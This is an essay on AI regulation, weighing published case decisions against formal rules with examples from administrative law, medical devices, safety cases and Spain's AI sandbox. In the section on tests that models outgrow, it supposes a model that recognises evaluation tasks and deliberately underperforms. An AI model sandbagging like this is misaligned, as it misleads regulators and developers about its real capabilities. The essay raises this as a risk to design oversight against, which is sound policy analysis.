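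In 2012 the case came back to the Court, which threw out the findings against Fox because Fox had no fair notice of the new policy when it aired the programmes. So an agency can change its policy fairly easily, but it will struggle to punish firms for what they did before the change.

The European Commission has a similar duty. In a 1975 case about Belgian wallpaper makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can briefly justify a decision that follows settled practice, but must explain its reasoning fully if the decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones. The AI Office has no settled practice yet, so it will need to explain its first decisions fully.

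#### The Rytr order

The FTC's case against Rytr shows how quickly an AI norm can disappear. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had used it to produce thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

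In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, one year into its 20-year term. It said that the facts in its own complaint didn't amount to a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The FTC admitted that it was changing course and said why, which is most of what *Fox* requires. A court was unlikely to review the change, because Rytr had no reason to challenge its release from the 2024 order. Competitors that had removed similar features after reading the order had lost a year of sales, and people misled by fake reviews weren't parties to the case.

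The FTC had approved the Rytr case by three votes to two. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, had objected that the tool had legitimate uses and that the FTC was punishing its maker for what customers might do with it. All five commissioners supported a case announced at the same time against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC made that order final after the change of administration. Two cases don't prove much, but a divided vote is an obvious warning that a norm may not last. Regulators that publish votes and dissents help other firms judge how far to rely on a decision.

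The reversal also had a limited effect. A 2024 FTC rule against fake reviews remained in force, so a business that posted them could still be punished, but the company supplying the writing tool was no longer considered responsible too.

### Designated precedent

An agency can make its officials more consistent by choosing some of its decisions and requiring staff to follow them. The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the Patent and Trademark Office, has a well-developed procedure for this. It has many judges, who sit in small panels and could easily contradict each other. Under the procedure that the office adopted in 2018 and revised in 2023, a decision becomes a precedent in these steps:

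1. A panel decides a case. By default the decision is routine, and later panels don't have to follow it.
2. Anyone, including a member of the public, can nominate the decision and explain why it should be a precedent.
3. A committee of senior judges reviews the nomination and makes a recommendation to the office's director.
4. The director decides. A "precedential" decision binds the judges in later cases with similar facts or issues. An "informative" one shows them what they should normally do.
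5. The board adds the decision to a public list, arranged by subject.
6. The director can later withdraw the designation, for example because a court has overtaken the decision or it no longer fits the office's policy, and the board announces this.

The 2022 recommendation from ACUS gives other agencies similar advice. It suggests choosing as precedents decisions that answer a new question, clear up confusion, or resolve a conflict between earlier decisions. In important cases, agencies should consider inviting outside briefs or public comments, which the patent board does only occasionally. They should also publish their precedents online with an index or digests, and clearly mark any they have overruled.

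Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can't use an earlier decision as precedent against a firm unless it has indexed the decision and made it public, or the firm actually knew about it in time. In the Wyndham case, the FTC's lawyer couldn't name a time when the agency had told firms to consult its complaints, whereas an agency with a list of precedents could cite that list.

Designation also eases the conflict between consistency and legitimacy. A precedent binds staff, but a developer can argue that its case is different, and the official has to respond with reasons. Outsiders can comment before the norm takes effect. In Larkfield's case, the regulator could leave the fine unchanged and invite comments for four weeks on whether the passage about attempts should guide later cases. It would then hear the case for the cheaper method and the hospital's concerns about rare but successful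 attacks.

The regulator could designate that passage alone, as the patent board sometimes does with one section of a decision. This would partly answer Justice Jackson's complaint in *Chenery* that readers couldn't tell how far the SEC's reasons extended. Designation would matter less for a regulator that publishes five decisions a year, since every developer will read them all, but it would still show which parts the regulator intends to apply again.

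The weakness of this system is that a political appointee, the patent office's director, chooses which decisions the judges must follow. In October 2025 a new director withdrew that status from a 2020 decision about when a challenger must name everyone behind its challenge, and gave it to a stricter decision from 2015. The judges remained consistent with one another, but the norm they applied was now the opposite of the previous one.

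An AI regulator could make such reversals less disruptive by publishing its reasons before a withdrawal takes effect and applying the new norm only to tests that begin afterwards. A developer that had rebuilt its testing around the old precedent would then have time to adjust. The regulator shouldn't make withdrawal much harder than that, because abandoning a precedent is already difficult and some precedents will turn out to be wrong.

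## Slow rules and precedents that are hard to change

One argument for publishing cases is that rulemaking is slow. Many American lawyers have complained for more than thirty years that it has ossified. If a rule on AI testing would be just as slow, a regulator has a good reason to teach through cases instead. That reason is weaker if rulemaking is faster than its reputation suggests, or if precedents set by cases are just as hard to change.

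### McGarity's complaint

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, borrowed the word "ossification" from medicine, where it means turning into bone, and used it at a conference at Duke University in 1990. The law professor Thomas McGarity developed it into a theory. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), he argued that notice-and-comment rulemaking had become so burdened by extra procedures, analysis and outside review that it was no longer clearly better than deciding case by case.

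All three branches of government added requirements to rulemaking. From the early 1970s, judges took what they called a "hard look" at whether an agency had explained its rule in detail and considered the alternatives. The Supreme Court endorsed a version of this review in 1983, in a case about an agency's attempt to repeal a car safety requirement, so agencies must justify removing a rule as well as making one. Presidents Ford and Carter demanded economic analyses of major rules, and Reagan demanded much more extensive ones. Congress required studies of the effects on small businesses.

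An agency can't predict which criticisms will persuade a judge, so it has to answer all of them. *Justice Denied*, McGarity's 2013 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, described companies hiring consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a rule's technical basis. In response, agencies regulate late, drop proposals or never start. They also turn to guidance and individual cases. A 1987 study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the agency responsible for car safety lost six of twelve lawsuits over its rules but only one over a recall. The agency came to rely almost entirely on recalls.

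McGarity argues that an agency that has gone through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule has a strong incentive not to reopen it, even when the rule is out of date. This reluctance to update old rules matters most when a technology is changing quickly. The agency also has less reason to experiment, since a failed experiment may be hard to undo.

### Counting the rules

Jason Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Yackee, a political scientist, thought that people had accepted the ossification thesis, the idea that procedural constraints slow rulemaking, without checking it. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they studied every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued a good number of rules fairly quickly, and concluded that their results "largely disconfirm the ossification thesis". Procedural constraints even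 seemed to speed rules up, although the effect faded, and perhaps reversed, as a proposal got older.

Those data start after the hardening had supposedly happened, so they can't show a before and after. For their 2012 study, Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, went back to 1950 and collected all the rules that the Department of the Interior had proposed or issued through notice and comment up to 1990. They compared the years to 1975 with the years from 1976 on four measures:

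- how many rules the department proposed and issued
- how many of its proposals became final
- how long it took to get from proposal to final rule
- how often it used less formal documents instead

Across the 2,718 final rules, the average time differed only a little between the two periods. The department finished most rules within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two. Yackee and Yackee called the evidence for ossification "mixed and relatively weak". They accepted that some rules get stuck, such as OSHA's long and unsuccessful attempt to regulate workplace ergonomics, but thought scholars had generalised from a few famous failures.

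#### Pierce's reply

Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012). Pierce first objected that they had counted the wrong rules. Most of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year are uncontroversial, and nobody thinks those are slow. The problem lies with the hundred or so a year that have large economic effects. Pierce admitted that supporters of the theory, Pierce included, had often described it too broadly.

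The measured times also leave out the work done before a proposal is published. Much of the work happens then, because a court may throw a rule out if the proposal wasn't nearly final. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found an average of four years' work before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior rules and estimated that most of them took six to eight years, rather than two. This is a stretch, because it assumes that routine rules need as much preparation as limits on toxic emissions. But the basic objection is sound, and it could explain the odd finding that procedures speed rules up, since agencies that expect trouble may do more of the work before they publish anything.

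Pierce also objected that the study compared two periods that were both ossified, since appeals courts had imposed some of the heaviest burdens before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978. Pierce preferred a comparison with the nineteenth century, when courts rarely reviewed agencies. A board that Congress created in 1852 to prevent steamboat explosions cut them by 80% within five years, while the modern car safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These are two hand-picked examples, the kind of evidence Yackee and Yackee had criticized.

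The last objection was that they had no standard for "too slow". Pierce suggested using the deadlines Congress sets, and cited a 1985 study that found the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. Missed deadlines are weaker evidence of slowness if the deadlines were unrealistic, and ACUS has warned that such limits can be unrealistic and lead to hasty rules or missed dates.

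#### What is still in dispute

McGarity later conceded more than Pierce had. In the 2013 testimony, McGarity said that the process works reasonably well even for many rules with a major economic impact, and limited the claim to "high stakes" rules that companies will spend heavily to fight. That narrower claim is probably right, but it is almost true by definition, since a rule that rich companies fight will usually take longer.

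Yackee and Yackee (2024) have since surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*. They found that state agencies also issue many rules, apparently quickly, and concluded that fears about procedure may be exaggerated. This matters for AI because the American laws on frontier models come from states. But the survey relies on what officials reported, and it doesn't address Pierce's objection about high-stakes rules.

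No study has measured the total time from the first staff work to the final rule for a large sample of contested rules. Pierce called this a major gap in 2012. Such a study would still leave out the rules that agencies never began.

A rule on how frontier developers must test their models would be contested by any definition, because only a few companies would have to follow it, they have a great deal of money, and a failed test might delay a product worth billions. The reassuring averages are therefore a poor guide to it. A better comparison may be the EPA's latest revision of its limit on fine particles in the air, an example from Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. If a rule setting the number of attempts a developer must allow per task took as long, developers would probably have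 replaced the models it was written for before it took effect. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who support government approval of frontier models, likewise worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI.

### How cases harden

An agency that works case by case finds it easiest to bring another case like the last one. Its staff know how to prove such a case, company lawyers recognise it, and nobody has to defend a new theory. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

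*Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, an essay about the FTC, applies the idea to the agency's privacy settlements. Because each step has to build on earlier ones, some options gradually become unavailable. Even a remedy that looks radical may not change the agency's direction. The essay's example is algorithmic disgorgement, in which the FTC makes a company destroy a model built with improperly obtained data. The remedy is new, but it can rest on an old theory of harm, such as that the company misled people about their data. That line of cases might not cover a company that told the truth about its data and then trained a harmful model on it.

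The essay suggests that the FTC finds it harder to change course in deception cases, where it has developed its approach carefully for decades, than in unfairness cases, where politics has often held it back. This is awkward for supporters of case-by-case regulation because the cautious, step-by-step reasoning that gives the FTC its legitimacy may also restrict it to small changes.

The FTC's record fits this account. Solow-Niederman (2023), in *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement*, examined 147 privacy and security cases that the agency filed between March 2013 and March 2023. In 86 of them (59%), the agency alleged only deception. In 50 of those 86, it accused a company of little more than falsely claiming to take part in an international privacy programme.

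But the numbers would look much the same if deception had been the easiest kind of case to bring every year. Anyone can compare a promise with what the company did, whereas an unfairness case may require the commissioners to agree on which harms matter. Lock-in is the stronger claim that the early cases themselves made later alternatives harder. Solow-Niederman argues that past cases don't determine future ones, and that the real limits come from public opinion, the agency's own habits, the courts and Congress.

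Those limits can change. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, told MLex that enforcement limited to deception could no longer protect consumers, and she and other former officials called their break with it a "paradigm shift" (Swift, 2025, *Khan, former FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint'*). The next shift may be easier, because in a June 2026 case about an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The FTC seems to have come to treat its past cases as fixed mostly out of habit, and a determined chair can change that.

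### Medical devices and their ancestors

Congress has written something like reasoning from precedent into the law on medical devices. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company can sell a new device if it shows the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an earlier device, and so on back to products from before 1976. Researchers have measured how long these chains are.

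*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. In 128 instances, the researchers couldn't identify the predicates for a device in the chain. Pai and Mordaunt (2021) complain in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that, in predicate chains generally, it quickly becomes hard to work out why the FDA considered a device equivalent.

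Small differences also add up. Suppose the FDA accepts software that misses one more tumour in every hundred than its predicate did, because a study of ordinary size can't detect a gap that small. If this happens for seven generations, the software could miss seven more tumours in every hundred than the original, even though each comparison looked fair. Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that others have named it as one cause of the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

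The same study lists the use of recalled devices as predicates among the concerns about 510(k). A well-known example is ProteGen, a mesh sling for incontinence that Boston Scientific withdrew in 1999. A year earlier, the FDA had cleared a competing sling partly because it resembled ProteGen, and that sling stayed on the market and became a predicate for others. A manufacturer's own recall doesn't normally disqualify a device as a predicate. In September 2023, the FDA proposed guidance that would ask companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

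#### AI devices

Most medical AI in the United States now reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 159 had gone through 510(k). Those devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. An earlier study, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had products without AI as their direct predicates.

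Some devices are only loosely comparable to their predicates. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found that three intensive care devices had predicates intended for different conditions, body parts or kinds of image.

These chains do include recent devices, though. Half the predicates cited in 2024 had been on the market for less than 2.2 years, and only 14 of the 141 supported more than one new device that year. The technology changes, but the FDA still asks whether each new device is similar enough to an earlier one. Companies have a good reason to argue that it is, because the median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for devices that went through the route for products without a predicate.

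Recall data don't show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than others. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Of the recalled devices, 97% had come through 510(k), but so had most devices overall. Devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. Those are also the riskiest kinds of device, so the difference doesn't show that full approval works badly either. The best evidence against chains of 510(k) precedents is that their reasoning is hard to follow and that there have been a few very bad failures.

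A recent reform deals with part of the problem by letting a company submit a plan for how it expects to update its algorithm, so that the FDA can authorise those changes in advance. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had summaries that mentioned such a plan, but the FDA had only just issued its guidance on these plans, so the number may well grow.

### A test that models outgrow

A method for testing AI models could become fixed in the same way. For example, the Larkfield digest's advice to keep adding attempts until the score stops rising might become normal practice. A rival developer's new model might then solve 39 of the 40 practice tasks on the first attempt. If more attempts didn't raise the score, the developer would stop, as the advice recommends. It would know that the model needs safeguards, but not whether the model could break into only a village library's systems or also a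 central bank's.

A model that recognises the practice tasks and deliberately underperforms on them would be worse. Its score might stay at 2 out of 40 however many attempts it gets, and the developer would record a low risk with the regulator's apparent approval.

Several people would have reasons to keep using the old method. The developer's lawyers know that the regulator has accepted it, and an auditor can check it easily. An engineer who designs a harder test will spend more money and may get a worse result. The developer could also argue, as device makers do, that its new model differs only slightly from the last one the regulator allowed. The EU AI Act's state-of-the-art requirement should prevent this, because the state of the art changes, but a developer would need some confidence to tell a regulator that its own published method is obsolete.

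Putting the method in a rule could make the problem worse, since the regulator might need years to change the rule. Whichever form it chooses, the regulator should decide at the start how the norm will end.

### Expiry, review and stated assumptions

| | What reopens the norm | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date | The norm lapses |
| Scheduled review | A date | The norm stays |
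| Stated assumptions | A model that no longer fits them | The norm stops covering that model |

Suppose the regulator publishes the digest in January 2027, and the model that solves 39 tasks arrives that July. With an expiry date eighteen months after publication, developers could keep using the outdated test for another year. With a review after two years, they could use it for at least eighteen months, and longer if the review ran late. If the digest had limited the method to models that solve fewer than 30 of the tasks, the method would have stopped applying to the new model as soon as the result came in.

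Scheduled review has the worst record. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to reexamine its main air quality standards every five years, but McGarity reports that the agency has rarely finished without being forced to by a lawsuit. By the time it completes one revision, the next is already well under way. Reviewing a two-page digest would take far less work than revising an air standard, but probably nobody could sue a regulator for failing to do it, so a busy regulator could let the review date pass.

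An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the norm lapses unless the regulator renews it. Without one, temporary measures tend to stay in place. American agencies sometimes issue "interim final" rules, which take effect at once and are supposed to be replaced by a permanent version after public comment. According to McGarity, many remain in place indefinitely. But with expiry dates, good advice would expire too, and a regulator short of staff might renew everything without reading it. Expiry also weakens norms that are burdensome to follow. A developer that would lose three months by changing its tests has a reason to stall if the advice will lapse in a year.

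Stated assumptions suit AI best because they depend on what models can do rather than on the date. Caputo proposes a similar "material-model-change trigger" for AI that government agencies use themselves. It would require new public process when updating the system effectively amends the rule it applies. The weakness of stated assumptions is that a regulator can list only the ones it has noticed. In 2027, for example, it may not occur to anyone that a model could recognise a practice task.

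A combination would cover more of these failures. The digest could end like this:

> We found this method adequate for a model that solves fewer than 30 of the 40 tasks and shows no sign of recognising them as tests. Developers should not rely on it for other models. This advice lapses on 1 July 2028 unless we renew it.

The expiry date is there in case the guidance depends on assumptions that nobody thought of. A developer whose model falls outside the limits would have to design and defend a new test, much like a device maker without a predicate device, so it would be tempted to decide that its model still fits. The regulator can check the number of solved tasks from the test records, but deciding whether a model recognises a test takes much more judgement, so the regulator should look at that evidence itself. Letting guidance lapse also spares the regulator from having to explain a reversal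 or admit that the original advice was wrong.

### Whether AI could make rules cheap

Much of the case against rules is that they require a lot of reading and writing, and AI is good at both. Caputo argues that agencies could use it to process large numbers of comments, while courts, Congress and the public could use it to ask questions about long technical records that only specialists can follow today. Judges would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools properly. If this worked, an AI regulator could write and revise rules faster and would need to rely less on cases.

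How much time AI could save depends on which stage it speeds up. In the study of toxic air rules that Pierce cites, the average rule took five and a half years, with four years before the proposal and one and a half after it, when the comments arrive. If AI halved the later stage and changed nothing else, the total would fall by only about 14%. A larger saving would have to come from the earlier stage, when staff gather evidence and try to anticipate every legal challenge, and AI could plausibly help there too.

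Opponents of a rule can use the same tools. A company that now pays consultants to criticize a rule could cheaply generate thousands of detailed technical objections, and the agency would have to answer every one that might matter to a judge. Caputo also points out that federal agencies are cutting expert staff while they adopt AI, even though someone has to check the answers AI drafts. AI also can't do much about delays caused by political disagreement, because a White House that wants fewer rules won't approve one sooner just because the agency wrote it in a week.

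Even so, AI will probably reduce the work of making rules, which will weaken part of the argument for relying on cases. But a regulator that drafts rules faster still won't know how many attempts are enough, or what to ask about a model that recognises its tests, and it may still have to learn that from individual developers. AI would also reduce the work that cases require. With access to developers' test records, a regulator could use a model to compare each new result with the assumptions in every published case, so its staff would learn the same day which advice no longer applies.

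## When a run of cases should become a rule

Suppose the regulator has reviewed hacking tests at four developers and found that three stopped adding attempts too early, as Larkfield did. It could keep reviewing developers one at a time, or write a rule that tells all of them how to test. A rule would save it from repeating the same review, but is worth writing only if the problem keeps coming up and the answer stays right long enough to justify the work.

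### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the best-known economic analysis of this choice. A standard is a broad instruction such as "do not release hazardous substances". After a firm releases a substance, a judge or an agency decides whether it was hazardous. A rule lists the hazardous substances in advance.

Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because the agency has to study the substances before it can list them. But a standard is harder to use, because each firm has to work out whether its waste is hazardous, and somebody has to work it out again in every case. Firms are also more likely to obey a rule, since they can easily look up the answer before they act.

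An agency does the work of writing a rule once, and the rule saves work every time somebody uses it, so rules suit situations that recur often. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of dry cleaning, where many small businesses would struggle to study the effects of their fluids themselves. A rule about a substance that hardly anyone uses might never apply. The case for a rule depends on how often firms face the situation, which can be very often even in a field with few reported decisions.

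The AI Act's requirement to test in line with the state of the art is a standard in this sense. Kaplow describes precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule, and thinks an enforcement agency's public statements can have some of the same effect. By this definition, the Larkfield digest is partly a rule from the day developers read it, whatever its legal status, because they then know in advance what the regulator will look for.

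Kaplow also raises a problem with waiting for cases. The agency will have to work out the answer eventually, and firms go without guidance until it does. A study could also supply many data points, while a single case supplies only one. For Larkfield's problem, the AI Office could test several models with 3, 10, 50 and 200 attempts and publish the results, which would be better evidence than any one review. But it would have had little reason to commission that study before it knew that developers were stopping at three attempts. Cases are a good way for a regulator to learn what to study, but once one or two have made that clear, it should probably run the study instead of waiting for more.

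### The break-even point in an invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and they count only the regulator's time. Writing a rule takes 1,000 staff-days, about an eighth of what a 36-person unit can do in a year, and checking each firm's compliance takes another 10. Reviewing one firm's case without a rule takes 50. For 30 firms, unpublished reviews take 1,500 staff-days and the rule takes 1,300. The totals are equal at 25 firms.

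Now suppose the regulator publishes the first case, and 60% of the other 29 firms fix their tests without needing a review. It still has to review the first firm and the remaining 40%:

50 × (1 + 0.4 × 29) = 630 staff-days

That is less than half the staff time the rule takes. Published cases would match the rule even if far fewer firms followed them. Each firm that follows the case saves the regulator 50 staff-days, so four of the 29 firms would be enough.

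However, nobody has checked the firms that followed the published case, 17.4 on average. Some will have misread it or applied it to a model it doesn't fit. Publishing saves 670 staff-days compared with the rule, or about 38.5 per copied case, so the advantage disappears if correcting errors takes more than 38.5 staff-days per copied case on average. For instance, if one copied case in ten goes wrong and each error takes 400 staff-days to fix, the average is 40 and the rule takes slightly less staff time.

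With AI safety, a mistake could be far more serious than that. If a developer misreads the digest and releases a model that can break into hospital networks, staff-days are a poor measure of the harm. The regulator could guard against such mistakes by spending 10 staff-days on checking every copied case, which would bring the total to 804, still well below 1,300. The comparison also favors the rule by assuming that it contains no errors, though a mistaken rule would be wrong for all 30 firms at once.

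Firms' time matters too. If working out how a case applies takes each firm 20 days longer than reading a rule, the 29 firms together spend 580 extra days, which uses up most of the saving.

The result depends on the number of firms and how long the norm stays useful. In the table, each firm has one test a year that needs an answer, and 60% of the tests after the first need no review.

| Situation | Unpublished reviews | Published cases | Rule |
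|---|---|---|---|
| 5 firms, one year | 250 | 130 | 1,050 |
| 30 firms, one year | 1,500 | 630 | 1,300 |
| 100 firms, one year | 5,000 | 2,030 | 2,000 |
| 30 firms, norm lasts four years | 6,000 | 2,430 | 2,200 |
| 30 firms over four years, new norm every year | 6,000 | 2,520 | 5,200 |

Publication raises the break-even point from 25 tests to 97. If five frontier developers each release four models a year, they produce 20 tests a year, so the rule would have to stay useful for almost five years. Any method of testing frontier models is unlikely to last that long. The estimate of 1,000 staff-days is also optimistic for a rule that rich companies would fight. At 5,000 staff-days, the break-even point rises to 497 tests, or about 25 years.

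So a regulator that considered only its own costs would almost never write a detailed testing rule for frontier developers. It might well write one for the much larger number of companies that build on frontier models or catch up with them later.

### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving towards rules, for reasons particular to AI. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. If a rule prescribed today's methods, developers would have less reason to invent better ones.

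Developers also have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety. Schuett and colleagues admit that it's unclear whether this favours principles or rules, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. They propose close oversight, perhaps with some regulators working permanently in the developers' offices.

They expect more rules as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. Rules would make more sense if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could improve those measures just as well as people inside, or if legal certainty were a major goal. In 2024 they thought that most requirements weren't ready to become rules, but that regulators could already specify what information developers should report.

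Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a way of finding out which practices are ready. (Three of the five also worked on the principles-to-rules proposal, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same idea.) In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. The document has four parts:

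- the scope, meaning the system and the conditions the argument covers
- the objectives, such as keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million a year
- the arguments that the system meets those objectives
- the evidence for the arguments, such as test results

Larkfield's original report had evidence, a score of 2 out of 40, but little argument. In a safety case, Larkfield would have had to explain why three attempts without running code were enough to judge what a determined attacker could do. A reviewer would probably have noticed immediately that this explanation was missing.

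Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to identify the best practices, then require those practices of later systems with similar capabilities. Companies at the frontier would keep writing safety cases, while those behind them would get precise rules. This approach makes sense when a capability spreads. If five companies can build a model with a certain ability this year and a hundred can in two years, the regulator would do better with published case-by-case guidance at first, and a rule would become worthwhile as the number of companies grew.

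But a company that catches up may release its model differently. If the first five developers keep their models on their own servers, a good practice might be to watch for customers who use them to try to break into networks, but this wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download. A rule drawn from safety cases therefore has to state how the systems were released as well as how capable they were.

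Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Safety cases may also stay confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator reviewed them properly. As one remedy, the paper suggests that regulators explain individual decisions, which would turn reviews of safety cases into published cases.

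Older industries moved in the opposite direction, from detailed design rules to safety cases, because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that firms following the rules were thinking about the safety of the whole system. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain made offshore operators write safety cases. A regulator that turns AI cases into rules should therefore still ask each developer to explain why its whole system is safe.

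#### What has happened since 2024

Lawmakers have mostly followed the advice to start with principles. The AI Act and California's law both leave most of the details to developers. The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring safety cases, since developers that sign it must explain in a report on each model why its risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification.

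The advice to build up regulators' expertise has fared worse, since the AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people. Evaluators now work inside some developers' offices, as the 2024 proposal suggested regulators might, but they have no power to order changes.

The accidents of summer 2026 prompted California to start moving towards mandatory standards. It didn't have a run of cases to draw on, because no regulator had published a reasoned decision about a frontier model. Its officials will have to get their evidence elsewhere, probably from the developers.

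The safety arguments are also getting harder to make. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model wasn't capable enough to do serious damage, and warned that this argument would eventually stop working. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Once developers have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model won't misuse its abilities, they have far fewer established methods that a regulator could write into a rule.

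### Spain's sandbox and its 16 guides

Spain has made the fullest attempt to turn supervised AI cases into general guidance. Its sandbox began work in April 2025 with 12 "high-risk" systems, which must meet special requirements under the AI Act. The systems came from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and healthcare products. In December, Spain published 16 guides. *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, calls them the result of the sandbox's "work, learning and experience".

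The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, after 11 of the systems had completed it. It cost about €4.3 million, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is roughly €390,000 for each system that finished, although the money also supported guides that any company can use. The guides aren't binding, but they could have wide influence because, according to AESIA's *Resources for using AI*, the European Commission's working group is supposed to use them as a basis for EU guidelines.

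If the guides were based on the cases, a reader should be able to trace at least some of the advice to a system that needed it. Two of the guides show how difficult that is.

AESIA's risk management guide, *Guía de gestión de riesgos* (2025), teaches companies to score each risk by multiplying its likelihood, from 1 to 3, by its impact, from 1 to 5. In one example, a system that recommends employees for promotion might leak their personal data. Nothing protects the database, so the likelihood is 3. The impact is 4, so the score is 12. The company accepts no score above 4, so it needs safeguards such as access controls.

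This is clear and probably useful to a small company that has never done it. But the promotion system is one of a handful of recurring examples that AESIA (2025) describes as hypothetical in the second guide. The chapters on setting a risk limit and on finding and scoring risks don't mention any of the 12 real systems. A reader can't tell whether a participant ever used the scoring method, or whether it caught anything the company would otherwise have missed.

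The other guide, AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025), explains the spreadsheets that participants used to compare their systems with the Act's requirements. It traces the recommended measures to good practice in the software industry, which Spanish and European bodies then checked. Participants could also propose their own measures, which the ministry would approve or reject, consulting outside experts if necessary. This was a sensible way to turn individual companies' lessons into general guidance. But the manual doesn't identify any measure added this way, and its examples of the procedure are test entries.

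The order of events partly explains this. Earlier versions of the guides existed before the sandbox began, and AESIA writes that officials had prepared them to help the participants. The companies tested the guides and helped improve them, which is valuable but different from deriving the advice from cases. The final versions appeared six months before the sandbox closed, so they couldn't include anything learned in those six months.

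Confidentiality is another likely reason. It covered the ministry, the participants and even the checklists, and the public version of the manual is still marked confidential on its cover. However, AESIA could have shown where its advice came from without naming anyone, for example with a sentence like this invented one: "We added this step because two of the twelve systems would have failed the trial assessment without it." Readers of the UK's AI Airlock reports can at least see which product produced which finding.

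Without that link, readers can't judge how widely the advice applies, and AESIA will find it harder to notice when the advice is out of date. If the regulator records that it added a step because two systems failed without it, it can drop the step once systems no longer fail that way, but steps with no recorded reason tend to stay. The problem could grow if the Commission bases EU guidelines on the Spanish ones, since officials in 26 other countries will know even less about where each step came from.

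### How older regulators made the change

#### Nuclear power stations

In the early years of American nuclear regulation, the Atomic Energy Commission judged power stations mostly one at a time. Each utility submitted its own design, and the staff reviewed it with few written criteria. Schuett and colleagues say that American nuclear regulation largely started with concrete rules and added a more principle-based approach later, the opposite of the order they recommend. That description fits the later decades but not the early years.

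The workload ended this. Between 1965 and 1970, the staff grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, according to the official history of American nuclear regulation. The average review for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months. The commission adopted general design criteria in 1971, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, issued the Standard Review Plan in 1975. The plan, which utilities could also read, told reviewers what to examine in each part of an application, what to accept and how to record their conclusions.

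The plan was guidance, so a utility could propose another method. It became harder to ignore in 1982, when a new rule required applicants to list every difference between their design and the plan and justify each one. That seems a good compromise for AI as well, because the regulator gets a consistent starting point and the firm can still propose another method.

The change was expensive for utilities, although it's hard to say how much of the cost came from writing the criteria down. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated that the cost of building a nuclear plant, after inflation, more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed much of the increase to tighter safety requirements. Utilities sometimes had to redesign plants that were already half built. But reviewers had been adding requirements before the 1975 plan existed, and a utility could at least read the plan before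 starting construction.

Written criteria can also miss important risks. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that regulators had concentrated on large equipment failures and paid too little attention to the kind of small failures and operator mistakes that led to the accident. It warned that regulations could become so long and complex that they harmed safety.

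#### Aircraft

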